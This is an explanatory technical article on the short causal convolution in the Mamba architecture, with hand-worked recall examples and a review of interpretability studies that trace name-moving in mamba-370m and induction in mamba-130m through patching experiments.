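# The short causal convolution in Mamba as a detector of local token patterns

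## What the short convolution is and what it can compute

Mamba is a neural-network architecture for text and other sequences. Albert Gu and Tri Dao proposed it in December 2023 as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture of most large language models. A transformer relates each token (a word or a piece of one) to all earlier tokens through attention, which requires keeping the whole context in memory. Mamba instead keeps a fixed-size memory, called the state, and updates it at each token. The computation per new token therefore stays constant however long the text gets. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) reported a three-billion-parameter model that matched transformers twice its size.

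A fixed-size memory makes it hard to look up something specific from earlier in the text. Gu and Dao tested this with a task in which a token appears for a second time and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. A two-layer Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task perfectly at about a million tokens, which they attributed to the recurrence that updates the state. A Mamba block also mixes tokens just before the recurrence, in a causal convolution that is usually four tokens wide and combines each token with those immediately before it. Later work on trained models has traced a good part of the lookup to this convolution, but experiments conflict on whether Mamba needs it.

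### The block in order

A Mamba language model is a stack of identical blocks. Each block takes one vector per token from the residual stream, the running sum to which all blocks add their outputs, and computes the following:

```
x_t   = W_x u_t                       input projection, main branch
z_t   = W_z u_t                       input projection, gate branch
x'_t  = SiLU( conv(x)_t )             short convolution, then SiLU
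Δ_t, B_t, C_t = projections of x'_t   coefficients for the scan
h_t   = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x'_t        selective scan: update of the state
y_t   = C_t h_t                       selective scan: readout
out_t = W_o ( y_t × SiLU(z_t) )       gate, then output projection
```

Here u_t is the block's input at token t. SiLU is the activation function v × sigmoid(v), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) analyses a 130-million-parameter Mamba with 24 blocks and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. The input projection doubles the width of the vector, so each block works on 1,536 channels.

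The convolution treats every channel separately, which is what "depthwise" means in descriptions of Mamba. For channel e it computes

```
x'_(t,e) = SiLU( b_e + w_(e,0) x_(t,e) + w_(e,-1) x_(t-1,e)
                     + w_(e,-2) x_(t-2,e) + w_(e,-3) x_(t-3,e) )
```

Each weight position is called a tap. Tap 0 reads the current token, tap -1 the previous one, and so on back to tap -3. The convolution is causal because no tap reads a later token. Training sets the weights, which differ between channels but are the same at every position in every text. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general formula that also sums over channels, but Mamba's convolution handles each channel separately, and channels mix only in the projections around it. In the 130-million-parameter version, the convolution has only 6,144 weights per block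 (1,536 channels with four taps each), compared with about 3.5 million in the block's large projections.

A single channel can detect an ordered pair of tokens. Suppose the input projection gives the channel the value +1 for the token "A", -1 for "2" and 0 for anything else. Suppose also that tap -1 has weight +1, tap 0 has weight -1, and the constant b_e is -1. On "A 2" the sum is 1 + 1 - 1 = 1. On "2 A" it is -1 - 1 - 1 = -3, and when only one of the two tokens is in its place the sum is 0 or less. After SiLU, only "A 2" gives a positive value. A channel can detect patterns of up to four tokens in a similar way, but all its taps weight the same single feature of each token, so detecting a large set of arbitrary patterns would take many channels.

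The convolutions have a limited range. One convolution covers four tokens, two stacked ones cover seven, and in a 24-block model the convolutions alone reach back at most 72 tokens. The model can use information from tokens further back only if the recurrent state carries it forward.

That is the job of the selective scan (also S6, or just "the SSM"). Each channel has its own small state of N numbers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, give the update for one channel in full:

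```
h_(t,e) = exp(Δ_(t,e) a_e) ⊙ h_(t-1,e) + Δ_(t,e) B_t x'_(t,e)
y_(t,e) = C_t · h_(t,e) + D_e x'_(t,e)
```

The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, a_e is a learned list of N negative numbers, and D_e is a learned weight that lets the current input bypass the state. The exponential is A_t in the short form. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so old content fades.

How fast the state fades depends on Δ, the step size. A large Δ wipes the state and writes the current input strongly, while a Δ near zero preserves the state and adds almost none of the input. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, where each channel's state is a single number, the update reduces to the gate used in older recurrent networks, h_t = (1 - g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, with g_t between 0 and 1. B_t sets which of the N entries in each channel's state receive the input, and C_t sets which entries contribute to the output.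 All channels use the same B_t and C_t, so one can picture the whole state as a table with a row for each channel and N columns, where B_t and C_t select columns.

"Selective" means that Δ, B and C vary with the input. In S4, an earlier state-space model, they were constants. Gu and Dao tested the Mamba block on a task where the model must copy tokens scattered at random among filler, and it scored 56.4% with S4 inside it and 99.8% with the selective scan. Only the recurrence changed between the two, so the comparison doesn't measure what the convolution contributes.

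In the original Mamba, the block computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from x'_t, the output of the convolution. Gu and Dao's pseudocode makes all three functions of the scan's input, and *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) confirms that this input has already passed through the convolution. The previous token can therefore affect what the scan writes, where and how strongly it writes it, how fast older content fades, and what the readout retrieves. Only the block's gate branch bypasses the convolution. The scan's dependence on the convolution also complicates experiments, because corrupting the convolution's input corrupts the scan too. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso make this point about their own interventions.

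### What Mamba-2 changes

*Transformers are SSMs* introduced Mamba-2. In the paper's equations, Δ, B and C are computed directly from the block's input u_t, in parallel with x_t, and only x_t goes through the convolution. The purpose was to reduce communication between processors that share a layer. In the original Mamba, each processor has to collect the complete convolved vector from the others before it can compute Δ, B and C, so each block needs two rounds of communication instead of the one that Mamba-2 needs.

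In a test with models of about 126 to 129 million parameters, the parallel projections also lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) slightly, from 11.76 to 11.66. The other changes are an extra normalisation layer and a simpler decay, in which A_t becomes a single number for each group of typically 64 or 128 channels. The simpler decay makes much larger states practical.

Taken literally, those equations would let B_t and C_t depend on the previous token only through what earlier blocks had already put into u_t. The public Mamba-2 code, however, convolves B and C along with x. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a theoretical study of Mamba-2, also treats the model as a local memory that feeds a linear state update. So a circuit from the original Mamba may well have a counterpart in Mamba-2, but the equations in the Mamba-2 paper don't reliably show whether it does.

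### Induction, recall and names

The vocabulary for in-context lookup comes from work on transformers. Induction means completing "A B ... A" with "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how transformers do this with two attention heads (a head is one of several attention units that run side by side in a layer). A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next, so the position of "B" also records that "A" came just before it. When "A" appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and copies its token, "B". One ordinary attention layer cannot do both steps, because the search has to match on a token's predecessor while the copying takes the token itself.

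Associative recall (AR) is a synthetic test of the same skill. The model receives key-value pairs and then one key, and must output that key's value. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi et al., 2025) gives the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is "3". The version with many queries is called MQAR. In the paper's data, keys and values come from separate vocabularies, so a model never has to work out which is which.

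Indirect object identification (IOI) is closer to ordinary language. The model must name the person who has been mentioned only once in a sentence. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use one prompt that introduces three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and in which Lauren and Isaac then give a necklace to somebody. The correct next word is "Lucas".

### A recall worked by hand

As an example, we use the sequence "A 2 C 3 A", which should continue with "2", and a single block of the original Mamba with weights set by hand. Letters in quotation marks are tokens, while A_t, B_t and C_t are still the coefficients of the scan. We represent each of the four distinct tokens by a one-hot vector, a list of four numbers with a 1 in the token's place and zeros elsewhere.

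Give the block two groups of four channels. In the key group, tap -1 has weight 1 and the other taps have weight 0. In the value group, only tap 0 has weight 1. After the convolution the key group holds the previous token and the value group holds the current one. (SiLU shrinks each 1 to about 0.73 and leaves the zeros alone, which makes no difference here.)

Suppose B_t copies the key group, C_t copies the value group, and A_t is 1, so the state does not decay. At each token, the scan then adds the outer product of the current token and the previous one to the state. This outer product is a matrix of zeros with a single 1 in the row of the current token and the column of the previous one.

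| Token | Key group (tap -1) | Value group (tap 0) | What the scan adds to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | empty | "A" | nothing |
| "2" | "A" | "2" | row "2", column "A" |
| "C" | "2" | "C" | row "C", column "2" |
| "3" | "C" | "3" | row "3", column "C" |
| "A" | "3" | "A" | row "A", column "3" |

At the final token C_t is the one-hot vector for "A", so the readout C_t h_t takes column "A" of the table. The only 1 in that column stands in row "2", and the output projection converts it into a higher score for "2". (The key group has rows of its own in the state, and the output projection can ignore them.)

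One Mamba block is enough for this, whereas a transformer needs two layers. The convolution combines "A" and "2" at one position, and the scan stores the pair and retrieves it later. The scan also stores useless pairs, such as "2" followed by "C", but these do no harm while its state has room.

The example gives each one-hot key its own column, but a real state has few columns (N = 16 in Dao and Gu's comparison of the two Mamba versions). When there are more keys than columns, the key vectors must overlap, so a query also retrieves a little of the wrong values. In line with this, Mamba-2 did consistently better on MQAR as N rose from 16 to 64 and then 256. Mamba-2 also did much better than the original Mamba at equal N, but Dao and Gu could not tell which of their changes was responsible.

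Hand-set weights show only what a block can do. Trained Mamba models tend to write a token's information into the state one position later than this construction does.

### The same block without its convolution

Without the convolution, the value the block writes at the token "2", the column it writes to and the step size all depend only on "2", so the write is the same whichever key came before. If there were also no decay, "A 2 C 3" and "A 3 C 2" would leave exactly the same state, and no readout could tell them apart. Order can affect the state only through the decay, which shrinks each entry by an amount that depends on the tokens after it.

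The simplest kind of decay does not help. Suppose that all entries shrink by the same factor a(v), between 0 and 1, whenever token v arrives, and that the query "A" reads out each value v with some positive strength s(v). On "A 2 C 3 A" the older value has to win, which requires

```
s(2) × a(C) × a(3) > s(3)
```

On "A 3 C 2 A" the answer is "3", which requires

```
s(3) × a(C) × a(2) > s(2)
```

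Multiplying the two conditions cancels the strengths and leaves a(C)² × a(2) × a(3) > 1, which is impossible when every factor is below 1.

A real scan is more flexible because its entries fade at different rates and the readout can subtract one from another. Suppose a slow entry keeps 0.9 of its content per token, a fast one keeps 0.5, and the readout subtracts the fast entry from the slow one. A value with three tokens after it has weight 0.73 - 0.13 = 0.60, and a value with one token after it has weight 0.90 - 0.50 = 0.40. The older value gets more weight, so the readout gives the right answer on both sequences. But on "C 3 A 2 A", where the right answer is the more recent value, "2", the same readout returns "3".

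So recall becomes harder, but not necessarily impossible. The rates can depend on the tokens in more complex ways than these. A model with two blocks could also recall the pair another way. If the first scan's state decays quickly, its output at "2" is mostly "2" with a fading trace of "A". That trace roughly replaces what tap -1 would supply, so the second block can store the pair. Experiments are needed to tell whether training finds such a solution.

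Removing the convolution before training tests whether the model can learn another solution, whereas disabling it in a trained model tests only whether that model relies on it.

### Swapping activations

Most of the evidence about trained models comes from replacing activations, the numbers that a component outputs, and measuring how the answer changes. In resample ablation, also called interchange intervention or activation patching, the researcher runs the model on an altered prompt, records one component's activation, and substitutes it during a run on the original prompt. If the answer changes, that component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Earlier studies often set the activation to zero or to an average, which can give the rest of the network inputs unlike any that occurred in training.

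The swap also works in reverse. Arora and colleagues corrupt a key in the prompt, which makes the model answer incorrectly, then restore the original activation at one place and measure how much of the correct answer's probability this recovers.

The hand-built block shows how such results can mislead. When the first "A" is changed to "D", so that the sequence reads "D 2 C 3 A", the block no longer produces the answer. Restoring the convolution's original output at the token "2" fully recovers the answer, because that is where tap -1 had picked up "A", while restoring it at the first token has no effect.

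The block outputs nothing at the token "2", so a researcher who examined only its inputs and outputs would find no sign of "A" there. The stored pair appears in the output only at the query. Arora and colleagues call this pattern direct retrieval, in which a single layer completes the recall at the query token and the value token shows no information about the key. The hand-built block shows this pattern even though its convolution performs a storing step inside the layer.

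Path patching is a narrower operation. Resample ablation of a component affects everything downstream of it, whereas path patching swaps information along chosen connections only. It works because the input to each block is a sum of the outputs of earlier blocks. To patch the connection from block i to block j, the researcher gives block j

```
input_j - output_i + output_i from the altered prompt
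```

and leaves the input of every other block alone. The taps of a convolution add up in the same way before SiLU, so it is equally possible to swap what one tap contributes at one position. Neither method registers information that the two prompts have in common. The choice of altered prompt therefore limits what an experiment can find.

### Precursors

A short window in front of a long memory is older than Mamba. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, found that the state-space models of the time were poor at lookup. On a task of repeating the token that had followed a special marker, a two-layer S4D model scored 35.6% where attention scored 100%; on associative recall it scored 86.0%, again against 100%. Their remedy was a layer called H3:

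```
Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )
```

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, with names borrowed from attention. The state of the shift component is a list of the last few inputs. At each step, every entry moves down one place and the newest input goes in at the top. The output is a weighted sum of the list, so the shift component is a short convolution in different notation.

H3 applies the short convolution only to K. The product with V then passes a value only if the right key came just before it, the diagonal component keeps that value for the rest of the sequence, and Q outputs it when the key appears again. Two-layer H3 models scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. This mechanism is nearly the same as the hand-worked example above, except that H3's design fixes which signal is delayed. In Mamba, the convolution covers every channel of the main branch, and training determines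 which channels use tap -1.

Olsson and colleagues arrived at much the same filter from the transformer side. Ordinary one-layer transformers never form induction heads, and they get little better at prediction as the context grows. If the obstacle is that a key must depend on two adjacent tokens, then supplying that dependence directly should remove it. They replaced each key with a blend of itself and the key before it:

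```
k_j  becomes  σ(α) k_j + (1 - σ(α)) k_(j-1)
```

Here α is one trainable number per head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This is a convolution of length two, applied to the keys. With it, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. They rated the experiment as medium-strength evidence about small models and weak evidence about large ones, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

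## Recalling a name: indirect object identification in a 370-million-parameter Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say they were the first to search for circuits in Mamba. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that performs a given task. They presented the work at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a network do what. They studied mamba-370m, which has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, each a single Mamba block. Danielle and Paulo give its dimensions in *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*: a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, 2,048 channels per layer and 16 state numbers per channel. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 39, which matters most below, is the fortieth.

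Ensign and Garriga-Alonso chose this model because it is the smallest Mamba that does IOI well. It gets about 96% of their prompts right. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI transformer in which researchers first mapped an IOI circuit, scored 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). These two figures can't be used to rank the models, because the GPT-2 test used prompts with two names and results depend heavily on how the answers are scored. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in more than 99% of their examples.

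### Prompts and scoring

Each Mamba prompt introduces three people and then mentions two of them again. In the earlier example, the first sentence lists "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren". In the second, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to somebody, but the sentence stops after "to", and the correct answer is "Lucas". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found results from two-name prompts misleading because the task was too simple. They wrote the prompts from four sentence templates and altered them in five ways. Every alteration changes one name and the correct answer, because swapping activations might otherwise have no visible effect.

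| Name altered | Names in the original | Names in the altered prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lucas, Isaac, Lauren; Isaac, Lauren | Martha, Isaac, Lauren; Isaac, Lauren | "Lucas" becomes "Martha" |
| Second | Isaac, Lucas, Lauren; Isaac, Lauren | Isaac, Martha, Lauren; Isaac, Lauren | "Lucas" becomes "Martha" |
| Third | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Isaac, Lauren | Isaac, Lauren, Martha; Isaac, Lauren | "Lucas" becomes "Martha" |
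| Fifth | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Isaac, Lauren | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Isaac, Lucas | "Lucas" becomes "Lauren" |
| Fourth | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Isaac, Lucas | Isaac, Lauren, Lucas; Lauren, Lucas | "Lauren" becomes "Isaac" |

To score an intervention, they compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. Let d be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the altered prompt's answer. Then

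```
score = (d_patched - d_altered) / |d_original - d_altered|
```

A score of 1 means the patched model behaves as the unpatched model does on the original prompt, and 0 means it behaves as the unpatched model does on the altered one. For example, if d is +4 on the original prompt and -4 on the altered one, an intervention that brings d to 0 scores 0.5. They added the absolute value themselves. Without it, a higher score would mean a worse answer on prompts that the model gets wrong.

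### Layer 39 as a bottleneck

The search began with resample ablation of each layer's input, one layer and one token position at a time. Only the chosen layer received the altered input, while the residual stream continued unchanged to the others. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects, averaged over 80 prompts.

Next, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed whole layers by setting their outputs to zero. They measured the probability of the correct name relative to the other names in the prompt and its altered version, which was 83% for the intact model. Layers 0 and 39 were again essential. By repeatedly deleting the layer whose removal reduced accuracy least, they could remove about half of the network with little harm. They saw the same robustness in GPT-2 small, so it isn't peculiar to Mamba.

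Neither experiment shows whether a layer moves information between tokens or just transforms each token in place. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cut off both routes between tokens, the convolution and the scan, by replacing the convolution's input with values from the altered prompt at every position in every layer. They then restored the layers one by one, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this for every combination of template and alteration.

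Layer 39 was always the first layer restored, and it had a large effect. Layers 39 and 15 were in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, which suggests that it mostly processes each token separately.

A layer's absence from a set is more informative than its presence. The replaced signal includes what tap 0 reads from the current token, so a set may include a layer that partly or wholly processes tokens in place. The search is also greedy and, like any method that swaps signals between two prompts, misses whatever the prompts share. There is much additional evidence that layer 39 moves names between tokens, but not that layer 15 does, a question Ensign and Garriga-Alonso left to future work.

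### Which tap moves the name

To see what layer 39 stores, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared the direction of each token's contribution to the state, Δ_t B_t x'_t in the notation of the scan, with that of the state at every other position. If the scan keeps a contribution, the state should stay similar to it for many tokens. They found such lasting contributions one token after each name. In the example above, the one for "Lucas" would be at "and". This similarity is only a correlation, and they warn against relying on it too heavily.

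Two mechanisms could produce the delay. An earlier layer might already have copied "Lucas" to the position of "and", or layer 39's own convolution might fetch it from one position back. For one channel, the convolution at "and" computes

```
x'_and = SiLU( b + w_0  x_and   + w_-1 x_Lucas
                 + w_-2 x_comma + w_-3 x_Isaac )
```

In the first case, x_and already contains the information about "Lucas", and tap 0 passes it on. In the second, the information is still in x_Lucas, so only tap -1 can supply it.

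The test first runs the model on a second prompt, with "Martha" in place of "Lucas", and records each of these terms in all 2,048 channels. It then runs the original prompt, replacing one tap's terms at one position with the recorded ones and leaving the rest of the sum unchanged. If replacing tap 0's term at "and" shifts the answer towards "Martha", an earlier layer had already moved the name to that position. If the shift comes from replacing tap -1's term instead, the convolution in layer 39 moved it.

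The result pointed to tap -1 at the token after the name, and patching the state was consistent with this. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced layer 39's state at the altered name itself, it had no effect, but replacing it at the next token or later changed the answer. So the part of the state that the model later uses does not contain the name until one token after the name appears.

The shift also appeared with ACDC, an automated method that tests a network's connections one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the score. The search started from a set of connections that gave at least 85% accuracy, and it tested the individual taps as well. The pruned circuit reached 88% accuracy on held-out prompts, and layer 39 again shifted names forward. This run did not distinguish token positions and used the same model and task, so it is more a check on the manual analysis than an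 independent replication.

None of these tests separates what tap -1 contributes from how the scan stores it. The block also derives Δ, B and C from the convolved vector, so replacing tap -1's term changes the name that goes into the state and may also change how strongly the scan writes it and in which columns. The name certainly enters through tap -1, but some of the measured effect could come from changes in Δ, B and C.

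It is also unclear why the model shifts names, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know. In associative recall the delay has an obvious use, because a key and its value have to be available at the same position. In IOI the answer is the name itself, which tap 0 could pass to the scan without delay. They saw the same pattern for entities other than people, and for names of several tokens the contribution appeared after the name's first token. An induction circuit in a smaller Mamba also shows off-by-one writing, so the shift is probably common in trained Mambas and not specific to IOI. The experiments show that this trained model relies on its convolution for names, but not that a Mamba trained without one would fail at the task.

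### The tap that is always zero

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso noticed that in mamba-370m the weight of tap -3 is always zero. Phylliida's *Mamba Lens*, the software library used in the experiments, lists the usual width of four for this model, but in practice the convolution combines only three tokens. If the zeros hold in all 48 layers, the convolutions alone can carry information back at most 96 tokens, instead of 144.

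Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a bug in the training code caused the zeros, though nobody seems to have confirmed or refuted this in print. Exact zeros throughout look more like a fault than something the model learned, because a tap of little use would normally end up with small, uneven weights. A fourth tap may still be of little use. In *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), which examined Mamba-2 component by component, a convolution two tokens wide brought a clear improvement and wider ones added little. The report of the zeros covers only mamba-370m, so other Mamba models may not have them.

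### Swapping one name for another

If the convolution delivers names to the scan in a consistent format, it should be possible to write in a different name by hand. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso recorded the scan's input in layer 39 at the token after each name, over a large set of prompts. For every name in every one of the five places they averaged 50 to 100 such vectors, so that "John" as first name and "John" as second name each had an average. Then they tried two ways of changing a name:

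```
replace:           x'  becomes  average(new name)
subtract and add:  x'  becomes  x' - average(old name) + average(new name)
```

An attempt succeeds if the model then gives the new name a higher logit than the old one. Replacement worked adequately, and subtract-and-add worked more than 95% of the time. This suggests that a name's identity is a roughly fixed vector added to the rest of the signal, which researchers call linear representation. The edit changes only the token after the name, so its success also suggests that the scan doesn't use a second copy at the name's own position. That copy would still hold the old name and should have interfered.

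Successfully steering a model doesn't always show what the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this on IOI in GPT-2 small. They searched one feed-forward layer for a direction along which swapping activations between prompts would change the answer, and found one that reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Yet swapping the layer's entire activation did not reduce the preference at all. The direction combined a part that differed between the prompts but had no influence on the output with a part that could influence the output but normally stayed constant. Swapping along this direction made the normally constant part vary, which created an effect that the intact model doesn't have.

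This illusion is less likely in the Mamba experiment. Its directions are differences between averages and were not optimised to change the answer. Complete swaps of tap -1's term and of the state in the same layer also change the answer, whereas a complete swap in GPT-2's feed-forward layer did not.

### First and second mentions

The averages of the scan's input were interchangeable across the first three places in the sentence, so an average for "Mary" as first name could stand in for "Mary" as third name. The fourth and fifth places, where a name occurs for the second time, were much less compatible with the first three.

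The task requires a second mention to count against a name, because the right answer is the person the second clause leaves out. If the scan stored both mentions in the same way, the repeated name would end up stronger in the state than the correct one.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso considered whether layer 39's convolution could produce the difference by itself, by detecting the period between the two sentences. After the fourth name it could detect the period, because tap -2 at the following "and" reads the token just before the name. After the fifth name, the taps at "gave" read only "gave", the name and "and", so the period is out of range, and would be even with a working tap -3. They conclude that the convolution cannot distinguish a fifth name from a third, so an earlier layer must have brought in information from other tokens.

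Their argument does not rule out that the verb marks a second mention, since tap 0 reads "gave" after the fifth name and "went" or "arrived" after the third. This seems unlikely, because the first three names are interchangeable even though they are also followed by different tokens (a comma, "and" and a verb). One of the four templates also has a comma where the others have the period.

The earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Layer 15 was in every set of layers that the greedy search found, so the task depends on at least one layer well before 39. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also ran positional edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between two layers matters at each token. They kept the smallest set of connections that still gave about 85% accuracy. In that set, nearly every layer before 39 feeds it at the positions of the names,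 as one would expect if layer 39 does its own shifting. But layers 31, 32 and 34 feed it at the "and" after the fourth name rather than at the name itself.

So some of the information about the fourth name has apparently already moved one token forward before it reaches layer 39. The patching results show that layer 39's tap -1 is the main route for names, but not that it is the only place where such a shift occurs. The attribution scores do not show whether layers 31, 32 and 34 use their convolutions or their scans for this.

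### From the state to the last token

Once the name is in layer 39's state, it stays there. Replacing the state at any position from the token after the name to the end of the prompt changed the answer. In the example, "Lucas" is more than a dozen tokens before the final "to", far outside the three tokens that layer 39's convolution combines. Even "Isaac", the name closest to the final "to", is four tokens before it.

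Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then replaced layer 39's output at one position at a time and found that only the last position mattered. The attribution method had kept some connections from layer 39 at other positions, such as "gave" and the object, but with very low attribution scores. When they cut all of them, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%, and the score from 0.877 to 0.873. Layer 39 thus collects names throughout the prompt but contributes almost nothing useful to later layers until the final token. The attribution graph connects it at that token to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and directly to the model's output. How the later layers turn its signal into a name is still unknown.

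### Comparison with the name movers of GPT-2 small

The term "name mover" comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes how GPT-2 small does the two-name version of the task. Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before. Induction heads also detect the repetition, using previous-token heads that copy information about the name's first mention to the token after it. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, the repeated name) then steer the name-mover heads away from that name, so the name movers copy the other name to the output. According to Makelov and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers in layers 9 to 11.

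A name mover does in one operation what takes several components in layer 39. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes it as attending from the final "to" mainly to the correct name and copying that name. The name can stay at its own position until then because attention keeps every position available. Mamba's scan has to store each name when it reaches it, before the second clause shows which name will be the answer.

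| Job | GPT-2 small | mamba-370m |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Not located; involves layers before 39 |
| Shift the name by one token | Previous-token heads, as a step in detecting the repeated name | Mainly tap -1 of layer 39 |
| Keep the name until the end | Attention can look back at any position | State of layer 39 |
| Steer the answer away from repeated names | S-inhibition heads | Not located |
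| Bring the name to the last token | Name-mover heads | Readout from the state of layer 39 |

In "name moving", the convolution therefore only shifts each name one position forward and passes it to the scan there. The state carries the name across the sentence and delivers it to the last token. Layer 39's convolution alone cannot choose between the names, because that requires comparing mentions much further apart than its three-token reach.

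The two models may also choose the name differently. Makelov and colleagues explain that in GPT-2 small, the signal from the S-inhibition heads is mostly about position. It steers the name movers away from the first or the second name in the sentence, whichever is the repeated one. In Mamba, the first three names are interchangeable in layer 39, which would be odd if the circuit identified them by their order. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open whether Mamba stores no order for these names or whether later layers still work when the order is wrong.

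## Induction in a 130-million-parameter Mamba

For induction, the model has to store a pair of tokens rather than the single names it stores in IOI. On "A B ... A", the state must record that "B" followed "A". Wang and colleagues looked for the components that do this in the 24-layer mamba-130m. In most of their paper, they compare the features that this model and a transformer, Pythia-160M, learned from the same training text. They also examine, more briefly, whether Mamba performs induction the way transformers do.

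### Three rounds of path patching

Wang and colleagues generated random prompts of the form "A B ... A", 128 for each condition, with the two "A"s 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens apart. They also made an altered version of each prompt, in most runs by replacing "B" with a different token. They then replaced activations in smaller and smaller parts of the model with those from the altered prompt and measured how far the logit of "B" fell. A fall of 9 makes "B" about 8,000 times less likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

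They first replaced the state just before the second "A", one layer at a time, to test what each layer had stored by then. The change could spread to later layers, but not through those layers' states.

The swap in layer 17 had by far the largest effect, lowering the logit by 8 to 10 at every distance. The effect in layer 20 was weaker and shrank as the distance grew. Wang and colleagues describe the remaining layers as mostly irrelevant, but the swap in layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 at distances 64 and 128, more than the swap in layer 20 did, and raised it slightly at distances 8 and 32. Layer 12 may help with induction over longer distances, or this may be chance variation. The published averages come without any measure of spread, and the effect in layer 15 also varied, from a rise of 1.32 at distance 32 to no change at 128.

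In the second round, Wang and colleagues located when layer 17 stores "B". The scan builds the state from the convolved vectors x'_t, so they replaced these vectors one position at a time. Only the vector at the token after "B" mattered. Replacing the vector at "B" itself changed the logit by at most 0.01, even though tap 0 reads "B" there.

In the third round, the convolution's inputs at the token after "B" were replaced one position at a time. When "B" was altered, replacing the input from its position lowered the logit by 9 to 15, and when "A" was altered, replacing the input from its position lowered the logit by 8 to 11. So tap -1 supplies "B", tap -2 supplies "A", and the scan receives both at once.

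| Replaced in the original run | Altered token | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of layer 17 | "B" | -9.65 | -8.09 | -8.73 | -10.16 | -8.44 |
| State of layer 20 | "B" | -2.02 | -1.81 | -1.48 | -0.99 | -0.66 |
| State of layer 12 | "B" | 0.63 | -0.54 | 0.79 | -2.18 | -1.94 |
| Layer 17, convolved vector at "B" | "B" | 0.00 | -0.01 | -0.01 | 0.00 | -0.01 |
| Layer 17, convolved vector one token later | "B" | -9.69 | -11.25 | -16.84 | -10.64 | -9.13 |
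| Layer 17, convolution input from "B" | "B" | -9.11 | -15.17 | -13.95 | -13.71 | -9.50 |
| Layer 17, convolution input from "A" | "A" | -8.27 | -9.44 | -11.35 | -9.07 | -8.96 |
| Layer 17, convolution input from "B" | "A" | -0.88 | -0.52 | 0.72 | -1.50 | -0.54 |

(The numbered columns give the distance between the two "A"s, and the entries are average changes in the logit of "B".)

The convolution in layer 17 is mostly responsible for joining the two tokens, though earlier layers may contribute a little. If an earlier layer had copied "A" to the position of "B", as a previous-token head does in a transformer, the input from "B" would also carry "A", and replacing that input should have lowered the logit a lot. The last row shows that the effect was small and in one case positive.

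The effect sizes are rough. At distance 32, replacing the whole state lowered the logit by 8.73, while replacing a single vector that goes into the state lowered it by 16.84. If the other vectors don't matter, the two figures should be about equal, as they are at distance 8. Differences between the random prompts may explain the gap. Discrepancies like this hardly affect the conclusion about where layer 17 writes, because the contrast between positions is much larger.

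The circuit takes "A" from tap -2 and "B" from tap -1, so it needs a convolution at least three tokens wide. The three working taps of mamba-370m would be enough.

### Comparison with the transformer's induction circuit

In the transformer circuit described earlier, a previous-token head records at "B" that "A" came before it. An induction head in a later layer uses that record to find "B" and copy it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the link between the two heads K-composition, in which the first head's output becomes part of the second head's key, so the key at "B" matches a query for "A".

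| Step | Transformer | mamba-130m |
|---|---|---|
| Join "A" and "B" | Previous-token head, at "B" | Convolution of layer 17, at the token after "B" |
| Keep the pair | Key and value stay available at the position of "B" | State of layer 17 |
| Find the pair at the second "A" | Induction head matches query and key | Probably the readout of layer 17; not tested separately |
| Output "B" | Induction head copies it | Output of layer 17; later steps not traced |

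Wang and colleagues conclude that both models use the same algorithm, which mixes neighbouring tokens, stores them in a key-value format and retrieves the value later. Their evidence for the mixing and the storage is good. Altering "A" at the moment of storage suppressed the answer "B", so what layer 17 retrieves for "A" depends on which token it stored "B" with, and not just on a list of recent tokens.

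The evidence for the lookup is more indirect. Wang and colleagues made no swap at the second "A" that would show how layer 17 forms its query. In the block's equations, C_t would be the natural place for the query, with B_t as the key. But as in the IOI experiments, the swaps changed B_t, the step size and the written content together, so "A" could affect the write in some way other than by selecting columns of the state.

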